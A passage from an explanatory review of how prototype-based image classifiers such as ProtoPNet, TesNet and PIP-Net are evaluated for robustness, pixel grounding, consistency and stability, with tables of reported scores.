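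| TesNet | 16.0% | 3.4% | 2.9 | 81.6%, 75.8% |
| TesNet without orthonormality | 16.0% | 2.2% | 3.7 | 80.0%, 73.7% |
| TesNet with neither loss | 15.0% | 1.6% | 2.2 | 80.6%, 74.6% |

TesNet is much more robust than ProtoPNet, and it stays just as robust without its disentangling losses. Removing them is the most direct test of those losses in any of the work on what prototypes mean. Sacha and colleagues conclude that TesNet's similarity measure is probably responsible for its robustness.

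Part of the gap in lost activation may arise because the two networks' similarity scores use different scales. If the squared distance between a patch and a prototype grows from 0.01 to 0.04, ProtoPNet's similarity drops from 4.6 to 3.3 (29 per cent). For vectors of length one, the same change lowers the cosine from 0.995 to 0.98 (1.5 per cent). The box shift doesn't have this scale problem, and the two networks are closer on that measure.

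A simple change in training helped ProtoPNet about as much as switching to TesNet. Sacha and colleagues covered random rectangles in half of the training images with grey or noise. ProtoPNet's box shift fell to 16.7 per cent, and an average of only 1.8 prototypes overtook the original one. With the same training, TesNet's box shift fell to 9.0 per cent. On Stanford Cars, the rectangles alone did not help ProtoPNet, which also needed a loss that penalises any change in a prototype's similarities when everything outside the highlighted region is removed.

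### What pixel-grounded prototypes change

The misalignment has a structural cause. The *receptive field* of a patch is the part of the image that can affect its vector. Neighbouring cells on ProtoPNet's 7 by 7 grid are 32 pixels apart, so a layer that combines each cell with its eight neighbours widens the receptive field by 64 pixels. Four such layers widen it by 256 pixels, which is more than the width of the image.

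Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2024), in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, point out that in most networks of this family the receptive field is the entire image. The smallest average they found was about 70 per cent of the image, for VGG19. The usual display still enlarges the grid of similarities to the size of the photograph and boxes the top 5 per cent. This assumes that each cell describes the pixels beneath it, but the network does not guarantee that. Swapping the rows and columns of the grid would move the boxes without changing any prototype's activation, because an activation is the maximum over all cells.

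Carmichael and colleagues' network, PixPNet, uses feature extractors with receptive fields small enough to cover only part of the object. It highlights exactly the pixels that can affect the matching patch, and each class score is a plain sum over the class's own prototypes. They report that its accuracy is competitive with that of similar networks. The small receptive fields make the highlighted region accurate, but they don't separate the prototypes from one another or ensure that a person would find the match convincing.

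They describe the older displays as misleading because any pixel could have contributed. Judging by Sacha and colleagues' figures, the actual influence of distant pixels varies a good deal. TesNet's strongest match lost only 3.4 per cent of its activation when an algorithm tried to weaken it by changing pixels outside the box. A wide receptive field lets pixels outside the box affect the match, but the size of the effect depends on the training and the similarity measure.

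### Consistency and stability

A prototype that matches the head in one photograph and the belly in the next has no single meaning, even if every box is accurate. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, measured this with the 15 labelled bird parts in CUB. They place a box of 72 by 72 pixels around the point where a prototype is most activated and record which parts lie inside. Let $a_{j,i}$ be the share of test photographs of prototype $j$'s class in which part $i$ is in the box. The *consistency score* of a network with $M$ prototypes is

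$$S_{\text{con}} = \frac1M \sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbf 1\big[\max_i a_{j,i} \ge 0.8\big],$$

the share of prototypes that have some part in the box at least 80 per cent of the time. The *stability score* is the average share of photographs in which the box contains exactly the same parts after the researchers add random noise to the image.

| Feature extractor | Consistency: ProtoPNet | TesNet | Stability: ProtoPNet | TesNet |
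|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 15.1 | 53.3 | 53.8 | 65.4 |
| ResNet152 | 28.3 | 48.6 | 56.7 | 60.0 |
| VGG19 | 31.6 | 46.8 | 60.4 | 58.2 |
| DenseNet121 | 24.9 | 63.1 | 58.9 | 66.1 |
| DenseNet161 | 21.2 | 62.2 | 58.2 | 67.5 |

TesNet is far more consistent with every extractor, and more stable with all but VGG19. The size of the consistency gap is uncertain, because the two networks were only 5.5 points apart in Jia and colleagues' later tests with ResNet50. The threshold may exaggerate differences, since a prototype that matches the same part 79 per cent of the time is scored as inconsistent.

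Another experiment by Huang and colleagues bears on separating classes, although they didn't remove TesNet's losses one at a time. A prototype for the chipping sparrow's wing has to match that wing but not the almost identical wing of the field sparrow. They suspected that this conflict spoils prototypes, so they built a head in which a class score depends only on the class's own prototypes. With ResNet34, the average prototype then had 8.5 similar prototypes in other classes (with a cosine above 0.6) instead of 3.9. Adding this head to their revised ProtoPNet raised consistency from 52.9 to 67.5. The same happened with the other three extractors for which they counted similar prototypes. Clearer prototypes went together with more overlap between classes, which TesNet's subspace separation loss is designed to reduce.

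*Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) extracts prototypes from ordinary networks after training, with three per class in the main comparison. Their consistency was 3.8 to 9.4 points higher than that of earlier part-prototype networks on four extractors, and their stability was 11 to 23.7 points higher, also on four extractors. Prototypes can therefore be consistent without disentangling losses, although the extraction step may itself separate features that the network had mixed.

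### Prototypes that add a line but no reason

Like purity, both scores and the ratings in Davoodi and colleagues' study assess prototypes one at a time, so they don't measure the repetition among prototypes that TesNet's orthonormality loss should prevent.

Some prototypes show irrelevant background. According to *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025), ProtoPNet's designers noticed this in their model and added a pruning step to remove such prototypes. The rectangle marking a prototype can hide the problem. In one of Davoodi and colleagues' examples, the prototype responds to background regions, but the rectangle around them includes part of the subject.

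Huang and colleagues found that training ProtoPNet's final layer makes some of the weights between prototypes and their own classes negative. A strong match with a goldfinch prototype can therefore lower the goldfinch score, although a reader would naturally take the match as a reason for predicting goldfinch.

To find out how many prototypes a decision uses, Davoodi and colleagues kept only the most activated ones for each CUB photograph and checked whether the prediction stayed the same. Ten were enough for most of ProtoPNet's predictions. Only 12 per cent of ProtoPool's predictions stayed the same with ten prototypes, and 39 per cent with 100 of its 202. Passing this test is much easier than guaranteeing a prediction, because removing a prototype also removes any support it gave to rival classes. Ten prototypes can therefore usually reproduce ProtoPNet's decision, even though proving that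 decision takes hundreds.

Having very few prototypes can lead to poor matches. On the seven classes of cats and dogs, TesNet reached about 88 per cent accuracy with one prototype per class, but the prototypes looked very little like the regions they matched. To classify a photograph correctly, the network only has to place it closer to the right prototype than to the other six, which doesn't require a close resemblance. With one vector per class, the orthonormality loss also has no pairs within a class to separate. Davoodi and colleagues expect more prototypes to give better matches until duplicates become too common, and recommend tracking how many are unique.

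### Evaluations since 2025

*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, published in November 2025, compares ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net on 22 measures, 13 of them new. The measures include how compact an explanation is and how stable it is when the image changes. The tests include images of birds and cars, animal photographs whose backgrounds differ between training and testing, and a task in which the network predicts 49 visible attributes of animals instead of a single class.

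PIP-Net ranked as the most interpretable and robust of the three. It differs from ProtoPNet in its softmax, its sparse weights and its label-free training stage, so we can't tell from the ranking which of these matters. According to the evaluation, learning prototypes with distinct meanings is still difficult. The evaluation used automatic measures, which don't always match people's judgments. In *HIVE*, scores for how precisely GradCAM located the object barely correlated with participants' confidence in the prediction.

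The results from 2026 are more favourable to disentangling. AMP's prototypes were less consistent and less stable without the hard constraint that keeps them perpendicular. This suggests that the constraint can make individual prototypes more meaningful, at least in a network designed around it. Jia and colleagues report only computed scores for the version without the constraint, so it is not known whether people would notice the difference.
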